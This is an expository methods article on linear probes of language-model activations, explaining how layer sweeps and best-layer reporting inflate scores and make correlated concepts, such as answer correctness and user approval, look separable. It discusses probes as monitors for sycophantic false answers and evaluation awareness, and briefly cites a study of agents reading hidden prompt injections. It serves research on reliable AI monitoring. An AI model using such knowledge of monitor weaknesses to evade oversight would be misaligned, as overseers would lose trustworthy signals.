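# How layer choice and layer-sweep reporting make correlated concepts look separable in probing

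## Linear probes, layers and what it means for two concepts to be separable

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from a language model's internal activations, while the model stays unchanged. If the probe predicts the label on examples outside its training data, something in the activations correlates with the label. Probes take little compute to train, and researchers have used them to look for the truth of a statement, the sentiment of a review, or signs that a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

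Probing is harder when two concepts are related. For example, whether an answer is correct and whether the user approves of it usually go together, since people tend to like correct answers. A model may represent the two separately, or it may represent a single quantity, something like "good answer", that predicts both. A monitor meant to catch false answers that please the user needs the two signals to be separate. Researchers can probe a great many places in the model, and their choice can affect whether the concepts appear separate.

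### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token a transformer (the standard design for language models) keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a running sum: the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information across from other tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP then works on each token's vector by itself. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this to a vector h:

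h′ = h + Attention(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Information that one layer adds persists until a later layer removes it, so neighbouring layers should hold similar vectors. But a concept that is easy to find in a middle layer may be hard to find in the final layer.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, Qwen3-8B has 36 and gemma-2-9b has 42. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) probed all three open models in *From Stories to Features*. A typical 32-layer model, such as the one in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. A 200-token answer therefore produces 32 × 200 = 6,400 vectors, and a researcher could train a probe on any of them.

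A token position is a token's place in the sequence. Position matters because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position can draw on the whole input. At the last token of the question, the model has not written the answer yet, so that position cannot draw on it.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, runs the model on them and saves the residual stream at one layer, either at one token position or pooled across several, for example by averaging. The probe turns each saved vector h into a score, w · h + b, where b is a constant and w is a list of weights that gives the concept's direction in activation space. Logistic regression finds w by fitting predicted probabilities to the labels. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses difference-in-means,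 which requires no fitting. This method calculates w as the average vector of the examples with the label minus the average vector of the examples without it.

The researcher then scores the probe on examples it has not seen. Accuracy is the share of examples that land on the right side of a cut-off. It depends on the cut-off and on how common the label is: if users approve of 90% of answers, a probe that always outputs "approved" is 90% accurate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids both problems. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

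AUROC = Pr(positive > negative) + ½ Pr(positive = negative)

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks examples backwards.

A layer sweep repeats the procedure at each layer with a separate probe. Plotting the scores against layer gives the layer curve. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of false answers to financial questions, AUROC rises from 0.67–0.70 at the bottom of the model to a plateau of 0.76–0.79 at about two-thirds of its depth. Many layers on such a plateau have nearly the same score, so small chance variations in the data can determine which layer scores highest.

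*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained one probe for each of 80 layers on each of six datasets, 480 in all, and kept the one with the highest AUROC from each dataset for further testing. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) scored every layer by five-fold cross-validation (training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating) and chose the layer with the highest average. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports the maximum over layers, which tends to be too high when scores are noisy, and states that it used the same scores to choose the layer.

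### A worked example: 1,000 answers

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 answers with labels for correctness and for the user's approval.

| | User approves | User does not approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Incorrect | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A probe that responds only to correctness gives every correct answer a 1 and every incorrect answer a 0. If we use it to predict approval, it is right on the 450 correct answers that users approve of and the 450 incorrect answers that they don't, so its accuracy is 90%.

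The probe's AUROC for approval looks just as good, at 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random approved answer above a random unapproved one, with ties counting half. The approved answer is correct with probability 0.9 and the unapproved one is incorrect with probability 0.9, so the probe ranks them properly 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. They tie another 18% of the time, which adds 0.09 to the 0.81.

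We can hold correctness constant by computing the AUROC separately for correct and incorrect answers. Among the 500 correct answers, every score is 1, so every comparison between an approved and an unapproved answer is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5. The same happens among the 500 incorrect answers. This stratified score is a probe's AUROC for one concept among examples on which the other concept is held constant. Here, it shows that the probe has no information about approval beyond what correctness supplies.

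Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a very similar example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. A confidence score separates an easy question from a hard one, and its AUROC for correctness is 0.9 across all responses but 0.5 within each question. A 90% overlap is also plausible in real data. In the online biographies that Klein (2026) uses in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

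### Four measures of separability

Claims that a model represents two concepts separately rest on some mix of four measures: whether probes can decode each concept, the stratified score, the cosine between the two directions, and transfer from one concept to the other.

The weakest sense in which two concepts can be separable is that a probe can decode each one. If one probe for correctness and another for approval both score well on new examples, the activations carry something linearly related to each label. But a model that represented only correctness would also pass this test, with an AUROC of 1 for correctness and 0.90 for approval. A high score also doesn't show how much a probe responds to a correlated concept. Klein trained 70 probes to tell surgeons from nurses, using ten fitting methods at each of seven layers, on data where gender matched occupation 90% of the time. In one model,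 65 of the 70 were statistically equivalent to the best in AUROC, but changing only the person's gender moved their occupation scores by between 9% and 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Moreover, a model need not use what a probe can decode. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same.

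It is much harder for a probe to do well on the stratified score by accident. If an approval probe scores above 0.5 among correct answers alone, and again among incorrect answers alone, it is using information about approval that correctness can't provide. The probe may still not be detecting approval itself. Approved answers might be longer or more confident in tone, and stratifying by correctness doesn't control for those differences.

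The probe's score may also combine approval and correctness. In an example adapted from Klein, an answer scores 1 point for approval and half a point for correctness. Every approved answer scores at least 1 and every unapproved answer at most 0.5, so the AUROC for approval is perfect, both overall and among correct and incorrect answers separately, even though the score also depends on correctness. To detect this, the researcher has to test how well the approval probe predicts *correctness* when approval is held constant. A probe that tracks only approval would have an AUROC of 0.5 on that test.

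Stratifying also leaves less data for each comparison. For a score with no information, the AUROC from m positives and n negatives varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)). With all 1,000 answers as test data, the standard deviation is 0.018 for the pooled comparison of 500 with 500, and 0.043 for the comparison of 450 with 50 in a single group. The measure that best separates the concepts is therefore also the noisiest, so a layer is more likely to get a high score by chance.

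Some studies keep only the examples on which the two labels disagree, here the 100 answers in the small cells. The correctness-only probe has an approval AUROC of 0 on those answers. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) did this with the correctness of two different models, which agreed on about 80% of factual questions. On all questions, a probe on another model's activations usually predicted a model's correctness about as well as a probe on the model's own activations. On the disagreements, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% in factual tasks. Overlapping labels can therefore hide a real difference as well as create a false one. The study trained its probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements can succeed by learning the reverse of the other label.

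The direction cosine is the cosine of the angle between two concepts' directions in activation space. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. It is not a reliable test of whether two concepts are represented separately, because it can be low when they are not and high when they are.

Two probe directions can have a high cosine even when the model represents the concepts separately. Suppose a model adds a vector u to its activations when the user will approve and a vector v when the answer is correct, with u and v perpendicular and of length 1. A researcher computes difference-in-means directions from the 1,000 answers. Going from unapproved to approved answers adds u, but it also raises the share of correct answers from 10% to 90%, so the approval direction is u + 0.8v. Likewise, the correctness direction is v + 0.8u. Their cosine is 1.6/1.64, or about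 0.98. It would have been 0 with 250 answers in each combination of approval and correctness.

A low cosine between two directions can come from noise or from prompt wording. Scherbakov and colleagues built directions for the same concept from separate sets of stories. With eight stories on each side, the directions separated new stories well (median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model), but two directions for the same concept had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the cosine rose above 0.9. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) describes a wording effect that more stories would not remove. Directions for "this is an evaluation" had a cosine of 0.9995 when they came from different items with the same prompt wording, but 0.37 when the wording changed. A cosine of 0.4 between correctness and approval therefore means little unless the researcher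 also reports the cosine between two independent estimates of correctness.

Another weakness of plain cosine is that it counts every dimension equally, including the thousands along which activations barely vary and which cannot affect a probe's ranking. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared it with a version that weights dimensions by their variance in the test data. The weighted version explained 98% of the variation in how well truth probes carried over between datasets, compared with 56% for plain cosine.

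Transfer is the score of a probe trained on one concept or dataset and tested on another. Ideally, each probe is near perfect on its own concept and at chance on the others. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports this pattern for probes on the middle layers of two small models. The pattern cannot appear when the labels are correlated in the test data. In the 1,000 answers, a probe that predicts correctness perfectly also scores 0.90 on approval, whatever the model represents, so the test needs data in which the two labels are uncorrelated.

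Poor transfer does not prove that two concepts are separate either. The hallucination probes in *Confidently Wrong* lost roughly 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC when moved between two sets of financial questions, though the concept was nominally the same. Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truth did little better than chance on answers that a model had changed to suit the user, but one probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. The narrower training had missed a direction that the domains shared. Ying and colleagues also found that their weighted cosine predicts transfer almost perfectly, so reporting both adds little evidence beyond reporting one.

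### Control tasks and selectivity

A high score may also reflect what the probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check that became standard. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe on this control task. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, their linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. On the second layer, accuracy on the real task was slightly lower, at 96.6%, but selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

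Running a shuffled-label control only at the chosen layer doesn't account for how that layer was chosen. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) retrained its probes on shuffled labels, which should give 0.5. The average over all layers was 0.488, but at the best layer the averages for the four writing styles ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, and one model reached 0.622. If a researcher picks layer 20 for its high score on the real labels and then gets 0.49 from shuffled labels at layer 20, only the real score has benefited from selection across layers. A fair control would also pick the best layer for the shuffled labels.

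### The choices behind one number

Before a single number appears, a researcher has settled at least four things:

- The layer. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) the best one for a truth probe sat at 64 to 80% of the model's depth in all seven sizes of one model family, and was never the last.
- The token position, such as the end of the question or the end of the answer.
- The pooling. Averaging over the whole response beat any single position at every layer tried in *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of hallucination detection.
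- The measure: decoding, stratified score, direction cosine or transfer.

These choices involve smaller ones. Noël scored 12 implementations of one published procedure, all consistent with its written description. Differences among the implementations accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the result, an order of magnitude more than differences among the models studied. Even without such details, reading each layer of a 32-layer model in three ways (end of question, end of answer, average over the answer) and scoring each reading on four measures gives 32 × 3 × 4 = 384 results to choose from.

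## Theory: why the best of many layers scores too high

A researcher who scores a probe at every layer and reports the highest score will, on average, report a number that is too high, even if each individual score is unbiased. The top score tends to come from a layer that was lucky as well as good, and the luck doesn't carry over to new data. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the bidder who wins an auction is often the one who most overestimated the value of what was for sale. The size of the error, called the selection optimism, is the best layer's score minus the score expected on new data for a layer chosen in the same way.

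### Scores as true values plus noise

Write the score of the probe at layer l as

score_l = μ_l + Z_l

Here μ_l is the score that layer l's probe would get on an unlimited supply of test examples, and Z_l is the error from having a limited number of them. Z_l averages to zero over many possible test sets, so if the researcher fixes layer 20 in advance, the expected score is μ_20. If the researcher picks whichever layer scores highest, the expected error of that layer is above zero, because a layer is more likely to score highest when its error is positive. On new data, the selected layer's error averages to zero again, so the selection optimism equals that layer's expected error on the test set used to select it.

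Suppose two layers both have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measured score is independently 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low with equal chance. The better score is 0.72 unless both scores are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. The better score therefore averages ¾ × 0.72 + ¼ × 0.68 = 0.71, although each layer's score averages 0.70.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, split selection optimism into the amount by which the reported score exceeds the best candidate's true value and the amount by which the chosen candidate's true value falls below the best candidate's. In one experiment, they picked the highest-scoring of eight configurations of a language model on 64 questions. On average, the winning score was 3.09 percentage points above the best configuration's true accuracy, and the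 winner's true accuracy was 0.44 points below it, so selection optimism was 3.53 points.

Cross-validation doesn't remove this bias if the researcher uses the same cross-validated scores to pick the layer and to report its performance. It stops a probe from being tested on its own training examples, but the choice of layer still depends on the test results. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) write in *Model validation in machine learning* that a score used to choose a pipeline "is also a selection criterion".

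### How large the excess is

The calculation is simplest when all L layers are equally good. Assume that their errors are normally distributed with standard error s, and that the errors of any two layers have correlation r. Each error then splits into a part that all layers share and a part of its own:

Z_l = s × (√r × C + √(1 − r) × O_l)

C and the O_l are independent standard normal draws. The shared part C raises or lowers every layer together, so it has no influence on which layer wins, and it averages to zero. Only the layers' own parts matter:

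expected excess = s × √(1 − r) × E_L

E_L is the expected value of the largest of L independent standard normal draws. *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows more generally how to obtain the moments of ranked, equally correlated normal variables from those of uncorrelated ones.

| Number of candidates, L | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 33 | 50 | 132 |
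|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E_L | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.08 | 2.25 | 2.60 |

E_L rises quickly at first and then very slowly. Trying ten layers instead of one adds 1.54 standard errors, while going from 33 candidates to 132 adds only about half a standard error.

The correlation r can matter more than the number of layers. It is probably high in most sweeps, since every layer is tested on the same examples and neighbouring layers have similar vectors. A mislabelled example, for instance, lowers the score at every layer. In the experiment above, Viakhirev and colleagues tested all eight configurations on the same 64 questions, and the winning score exceeded the best true accuracy by 3.09 points. When each configuration instead got its own eight questions, the excess was 18.87 points. Across all their comparisons, separate items gave a median of 4.9 times as much excess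 as shared items for the same total number of items.

Using a single value of r is a simplification, because layers 14 and 15 will have more similar errors than layers 2 and 30. A researcher can estimate the correlations by repeatedly resampling the test examples and rescoring every layer. The assumption of normal errors is also imperfect for small test sets. Viakhirev and colleagues found that the real excess was typically 0.89 times what a normal model with the same correlations predicted. The ratio was 0.60 with 16 test items and 0.96 with 1,024. They also proved an upper limit that holds whatever the shape of the noise, as long as no two errors are negatively correlated. For 33 layers with equal standard errors, this limit is 5.6s, compared with 2.08s for independent normal errors, so it is too loose to use as an estimate.

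### The 1,000 answers again

In the 1,000-answer example, users approve of 450 of the 500 correct answers and disapprove of the other 50. Suppose the model represents correctness but no other information about approval. The stratified score for approval among correct answers then has a true value of 0.5 at every layer. Its standard error is 0.043 if the researcher trained the probes on other data and tests them on all 1,000 answers.

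A 32-layer model offers 33 places to probe: the residual stream before the first layer and after each of the 32. If the errors are independent, the best of the 33 has an expected score of

0.5 + 0.043 × 2.08 ≈ 0.59

With r = 0.9, the factor √(1 − r) is 0.316 and the expected best score is about 0.53. In both cases, no layer actually contains any information about approval beyond correctness.

When 500 answers are compared with 500 others and there is no signal, the standard error is 0.018. Choosing the best layer then adds 0.038 to the score if the layers' errors are independent, or 0.012 if they are correlated at r = 0.9. The stratified score is therefore inflated more than twice as much as the overall score. The difference is even larger in this example, because the overall AUROC for approval is about 0.90 and scores that high vary less.

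The problem gets worse as the concepts become more correlated. Each row of the following table has the same 500 correct answers, and only the number of them that users approve of changes. The true stratified score is 0.5 in every row.

| Approved / not approved | Standard error | Expected best of 33, independent errors | Expected best of 33, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 / 250 | 0.026 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
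| 400 / 100 | 0.032 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 450 / 50 | 0.043 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 475 / 25 | 0.059 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 490 / 10 | 0.092 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The number of answers in the smaller cell, n, limits the precision. When n is much smaller than the number in the larger cell, the standard error is close to 1/√(12n) however many answers the larger cell holds. Adding 1,000 more correct answers that users approve of would lower the standard error only from 0.043 to 0.042. The researcher needs more correct answers that users dislike, which are rare because the concepts are correlated. Picking the best layer can therefore inflate the score most in the comparison on which a claim of separateness depends.

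Averaging the stratified scores for correct and incorrect answers reduces the standard error to 0.030. The expected best score among 33 layers then falls to 0.56 if the layers' errors are independent, or 0.52 if they are correlated at r = 0.9.

### Adding token positions

Now suppose the researcher also tries four token positions: the end of the question, and the first, middle and last tokens of the answer. This makes 4 × 33 = 132 candidates. If all the errors are independent, the expected best score rises from 0.59 to 0.61. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, it rises from 0.528 to 0.535.

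Both increases are small, but the second calculation is probably too optimistic. A probe at the end of the question can't draw on the answer at all, so its errors may have little in common with those of a probe at the end of the answer. Say the correlation is 0.9 between layers at the same position and 0.5 between positions. The researcher is then choosing among four fairly different positions as well as among 33 similar layers, and the expected excess is roughly

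0.043 × (0.66 + 0.67) ≈ 0.057

The 0.66 comes from the choice of layer and the 0.67 from the choice of position. The expected best score is now 0.56, and the excess has doubled. New candidates increase the bias most when their errors differ from those of the existing candidates.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) describes a much wider search, for places in a language model where the distances between demographic groups match the distances between those groups' answers in opinion surveys. The search covered 1,089 locations, 1,024 of them attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention step. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best head still reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 with the survey data in the top 5% of shuffles, depending on the type of group. The best heads on the real labels scored higher, at 0.45 to 0.74, but a correlation of 0.4 from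 such a search would be weak evidence of a real match.

### When some layers really are better

Selection optimism is largest when all layers are equally good. If one layer has a true AUROC of 0.80, the others have 0.60 and the standard error is 0.02, the better layer scores highest almost every time, whatever its sampling error, so selection adds almost no optimism.

Real candidates usually fall somewhere in between. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the winner's curse on a leaderboard of 173 models that had attempted the same 500 software tasks. The two leaders had solved 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points. The formula for equally good models with independent errors would give about 4.9 points. The estimate is much lower because most of the models had no realistic chance of ranking first and all of them attempted the same tasks. Inflation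 in layer sweeps can also be well below the worst case. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the selection optimism was between 0.001 and 0.019 in accuracy.

A plateau in the layer curve is closer to the worst case, since many layers have nearly the same true score. Plateaus near an AUROC of 1 are an exception, because noise can barely raise the score any further. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probed every layer of two small models for social bias. On the easy version of the task, the AUROC was about 1 at every layer, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. On a harder version with mixed data, the best layer beat the last one by 0.9 to 6.0 AUROC points. A gain near 0.9 points could come from selection alone, but a gain of 6 points would require a small test set or a real difference between layers.

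Even when the best score is reliable, the choice of best layer may not be. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports all layers instead of naming the best one because, it says, ties decide the winner when scores are saturated. Finding that correctness peaks at layer 20 and approval at layer 14 therefore doesn't by itself show that the model handles them separately. If 33 layers are tied and have independent errors, two probes for the same concept, tested on separate data, would have the same best layer only 1 time in 33.

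### Circular analysis in neuroimaging

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before researchers began probing language models. A brain scan measures activity at around 100,000 small volumes called voxels, and a typical study selects the voxels that respond to a task and analyses only those. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed that using the same data for selection and analysis can distort the results. They checked all 134 functional MRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them.

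In one of their demonstrations, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select voxels that differed between conditions. They then split the data in two, trained a linear classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier appeared to decode two concepts, the object's category and the person's task, with over 90% accuracy. But the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy fell to about 75% for the category and to chance for the task, which the circular analysis had made look decodable.

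A layer sweep should usually distort results much less than voxel selection does, because picking among 33 layers leaves far less room to fit noise than picking among 100,000 voxels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of bias that apply equally well to probing. Selection can distort an estimate, as it did here, and it can also lead researchers to report accurate results selectively.

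### More data removes the noise but not the change of claim

The distortion shrinks as the test set grows. Xu and colleagues prove that the winner's bias among tied candidates falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of test items, so halving it takes four times as many items. If the proportions in each cell stay the same, reducing the expected excess in the 1,000-answer example to 0.01 would take about 8,000 answers if r is 0.9 and about 80,000 if the errors are independent.

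Selective reporting doesn't go away with more data. Suppose the true stratified score for approval is 0.65 at three layers and 0.50 at the other 30. With unlimited data, the best layer scores exactly 0.65, and the average over all layers is 0.51. There is no selection optimism, and *some layer* does separate approval from correctness. But a paper may conclude that *the model* separates them, which a reader would probably take to describe more than three layers out of 33.

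The two problems need different remedies. Scoring the chosen layer on untouched data corrects the 0.59 that came from noise. It won't change the 0.65, because that layer will score 0.65 again on any new data. Researchers can address that problem by stating the claim more narrowly or reporting the other 30 layers.

### When one layer is enough

One can reasonably argue that the other 30 layers don't matter. A layer near the bottom may not have computed the concept yet, and a layer near the top may have discarded it, so a probe could fail at those layers even if the model represents approval separately in the middle. If even one layer contains information about approval that correctness can't supply, the model has that information, and a monitor can read it from that layer. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), a study of agents that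 encounter hostile instructions hidden in what they read, interprets its best-layer AUROC this way, as the strongest signal that can be decoded rather than the performance of a procedure for choosing layers.

The argument is sound for the stratified score if a test that corrects for the search shows that the result at the chosen layer is too strong to be the best of 33 chance results. The neuroscientists reached a similar position. In Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, five researchers who had taken different sides in the debate agreed that estimates from selected data are not useful measures of effect size. They disagreed about whether to publish such estimates. Lindquist saw no inherent problem in reporting them, with suitable caveats, when the aim is to detect an effect rather than measure it. Nichols pointed out that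 the bias shrinks to zero as the true effect grows relative to the noise.

An existence claim also doesn't imply that the model uses the information, or even that the model computed it. In the harder task of *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, the best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases. The paper attributes this to the wording of the input, since information about individual words is strongest in early layers. A probe for approval that works best at layer 1 might likewise be detecting polite phrases.

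Picking a different layer for each concept adds another complication. If layer 10 has information about approval beyond correctness, and layer 20 has information about correctness beyond approval, a monitor could tell the concepts apart by reading both layers, but this wouldn't show that any single layer has both kinds of information.

The argument fails for cosine and transfer. A low cosine at one layer may only mean that one of the two directions is badly estimated there, and a probe can transfer poorly because it is a poor probe. The argument also fails for the claim that the model does *not* separate two concepts. A researcher making that claim has to check every layer, preferably at several token positions, because a single exception would refute it.

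### Which way selection pushes each measure

Whether selection makes two concepts look more separate or less depends on the measure and on what the researcher looks for.

| The researcher picks the layer with | Reported value | Favours the finding that the concepts are |
|---|---|---|
| the highest AUROC for each concept | too high | separate, but only weakly |
| the highest stratified score | too high | separate |
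| the lowest cosine | too low | separate |
| the weakest transfer | too low | separate |
| the highest cosine or strongest transfer | too high | shared |

High AUROCs for both concepts are weak evidence that a model represents them separately, because a model that represents only correctness can also produce them. Choosing the lowest score across layers biases the result downward by as much as choosing the highest biases it upward. If the true transfer AUROC is 0.5 at all 33 layers and the standard error is 0.043, the lowest-scoring layer is expected to score 0.41 if errors are independent across layers and 0.47 if they are correlated at r = 0.9.

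A study that finds concepts separate even at the layer with the strongest transfer has passed a harder test. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* illustrates how much the choice of layer can matter. It trained probes on medical answers in textbook style and tested them on the same facts in other styles. The average gap in AUROC between styles was 0.095 with the best layer for each style, but 0.160 with a layer chosen from textbook data alone. The difference may not all be noise, since some layers may really transfer better, but reporting only the first number would make the styles seem to have more in common.

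Many studies choose the layer by one measure and report another, for example by picking the layer with the best AUROC and giving the cosine there. *The random analyst* (2026) covers this case. If the errors of the two measures have correlation ρ, and the candidates are independent and equally good, then

expected shift = ρ × s × E_L

where s is now the standard error of the reported measure. With ρ = 0 the choice adds no bias from noise. With ρ = 0.3 it adds 30% of what direct selection would add, and a negative ρ reverses the direction.

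It isn't always obvious when ρ is zero. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then compared A with B in those voxels. The difference should have been significant at the 5% level in about 5 of 100 simulations, but it was significant in 20, because voxels where noise had raised the response to A were more likely to be selected. Similarly, if the correctness score and the transfer score from correctness to approval use the same test answers, a layer where chance has raised the first may also have a raised second score.

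Selection does less harm to a comparison if it inflates both sides equally. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) picks the best direction at each layer using the same data on which it reports the result, and notes that this "favors every layer alike". The scores may be too high, but the differences between layers should be roughly right. Comparing an overall AUROC with a stratified score is still biased, because the stratified score is noisier and selection raises it more.

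### Noisy directions look perpendicular

Even if the researcher looks at only one layer, cosines make two probes' directions look more perpendicular than they are, because each direction is estimated independently and with error.

Let a be the cosine between the estimated direction for correctness and the true one. If both have length 1, then

estimate = a × true direction + √(1 − a²) × noise direction

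Let b be the corresponding cosine for approval. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.016. The noise in one estimate therefore has almost no overlap with the noise in the other or with either true direction, and what remains is

observed cosine ≈ a × b × true cosine

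If the true cosine is 0.8 and both a and b are 0.7, the observed cosine is about 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.39, so two directions that are mostly the same appear mostly different. The random overlaps are larger if the activations vary along only a few dimensions, but they still average to zero.

An a of 0.7 is realistic for small datasets. Two independent estimates of the same direction have an expected cosine of a², and Scherbakov and colleagues observed cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 for directions built from eight stories on each side, which implies an a of 0.62 to 0.69. We can use the same relation to correct the observed cosine between two concepts by dividing it by the square root of the product of their same-concept cosines. With an a of 0.7, this gives 0.39 / √(0.49 × 0.49) ≈ 0.8, the true value. Robbani similarly used the reliability of the survey data and of the model's representations to calculate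 the highest correlation one could expect to observe, which was between 0.84 and 0.96, and judged the actual correlations against that ceiling.

Shrinkage makes choosing the lowest cosine especially risky. Suppose the true cosine between two concept directions is 0.8 at every layer, but two estimates of the same direction have a cosine of 0.9 in the middle of the model and 0.3 at layer 1. The observed cosine between the concepts will be about 0.72 in the middle and 0.24 at layer 1. A researcher looking for the layer where the concepts are most distinct would choose layer 1, where the estimated directions are least reliable.

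This analysis assumes that the errors in the two directions are independent, which is reasonable if each direction comes from its own set of examples. When both come from the same 1,000 answers, the errors are correlated because the two labels agree on 90% of the answers. With difference-in-means, the noise in the approval and correctness directions then has an expected cosine of 0.8, so it moves the observed cosine towards 0.8 instead of 0. With 250 answers in each combination of approval and correctness, the errors are uncorrelated, and noise again makes the directions look closer to perpendicular than they are.

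## Re-estimation studies: how much of a best-layer score survives on new data

The most direct way to measure selection optimism is to choose the layer on some of the data and score the probe on the rest. Several recent studies have done this or something close to it, and in most of them the best layer's score barely changed. In one search over 1,089 places in a model, however, some scores fell by as much as 0.24.

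### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation is enough when the researcher has fixed the layer in advance. If the data are also to choose the layer, nested cross-validation adds a second loop inside the first:

1. Divide the examples into outer folds and set one aside as test data.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining examples at every layer, and average each layer's validation scores. This is the inner loop.
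3. Choose the layer with the highest average.
4. Train a new probe at that layer on all the remaining examples, and score it once on the test fold.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds as test data, and average the test scores.

The following table uses invented stratified scores for approval, with three outer folds and three layers.

| Outer fold | Validation scores at layers 12, 16, 20 | Layer chosen | Test scores at layers 12, 16, 20 | Test score at the chosen layer |
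|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.60 | 16 | 0.61, 0.57, 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.63, 0.59, 0.60 | 12 | 0.56, 0.61, 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.58, 0.60, 0.61 | 20 | 0.57, 0.59, 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average | | | 0.58, 0.59, 0.60 | 0.57 |

A researcher who averages the test scores by layer and reports the highest average gets 0.60, at layer 20. Nested cross-validation uses only the last column and gives 0.57, so the estimated selection optimism is 0.03. Because a different layer won in each fold, 0.57 estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, rather than how well any particular layer does. To get a probe for use, the researcher runs the selection once more on all the data.

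Baygin and colleagues give the number of models to train in nested cross-validation as outer folds × (inner folds × candidates + 1). Five outer folds, three inner folds and 33 layers require 5 × (3 × 33 + 1) = 500 probes, compared with 165 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation. Linear probes train quickly, so this is rarely a problem.

Dividing the examples into folds is easier to get wrong. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent units if the classifier is meant for new people. Likewise, if a dataset has five answers to each question, all five belong in the same fold. Otherwise the probe can do well on the test fold by recognising the question.

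The method became well known through work on gene-expression data. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) simulated data with no difference between the two classes. Cross-validation made the best-tuned classifiers look better than chance, while nested cross-validation gave nearly the right error rate. Cawley and Talbot (2010) later showed that this kind of bias can be as large as the differences in performance between learning algorithms.

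### Studies that found little inflation

*Character Information in Language Models* has the broadest measurement. It tested whether probes can read properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from 12 evenly spaced layers in each of 16 models from seven families. Each of the 11 tasks had about 800 examples, split into three folds so that no word appeared in both training and test data. For each test fold, the researchers chose the layer that scored best on the other two. Reporting the best layer instead would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. These figures are averages over models, so the inflation in a single model may have been larger.

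This procedure differs slightly from nested cross-validation because the test examples have some influence on the choice of layer, as the paper acknowledges. When fold 1 is the test fold, the procedure chooses the layer using scores on folds 2 and 3, but the probe scored on fold 2 was trained on folds 1 and 3. The effect is probably small, because the scores on fold 1 are not used to choose the layer.

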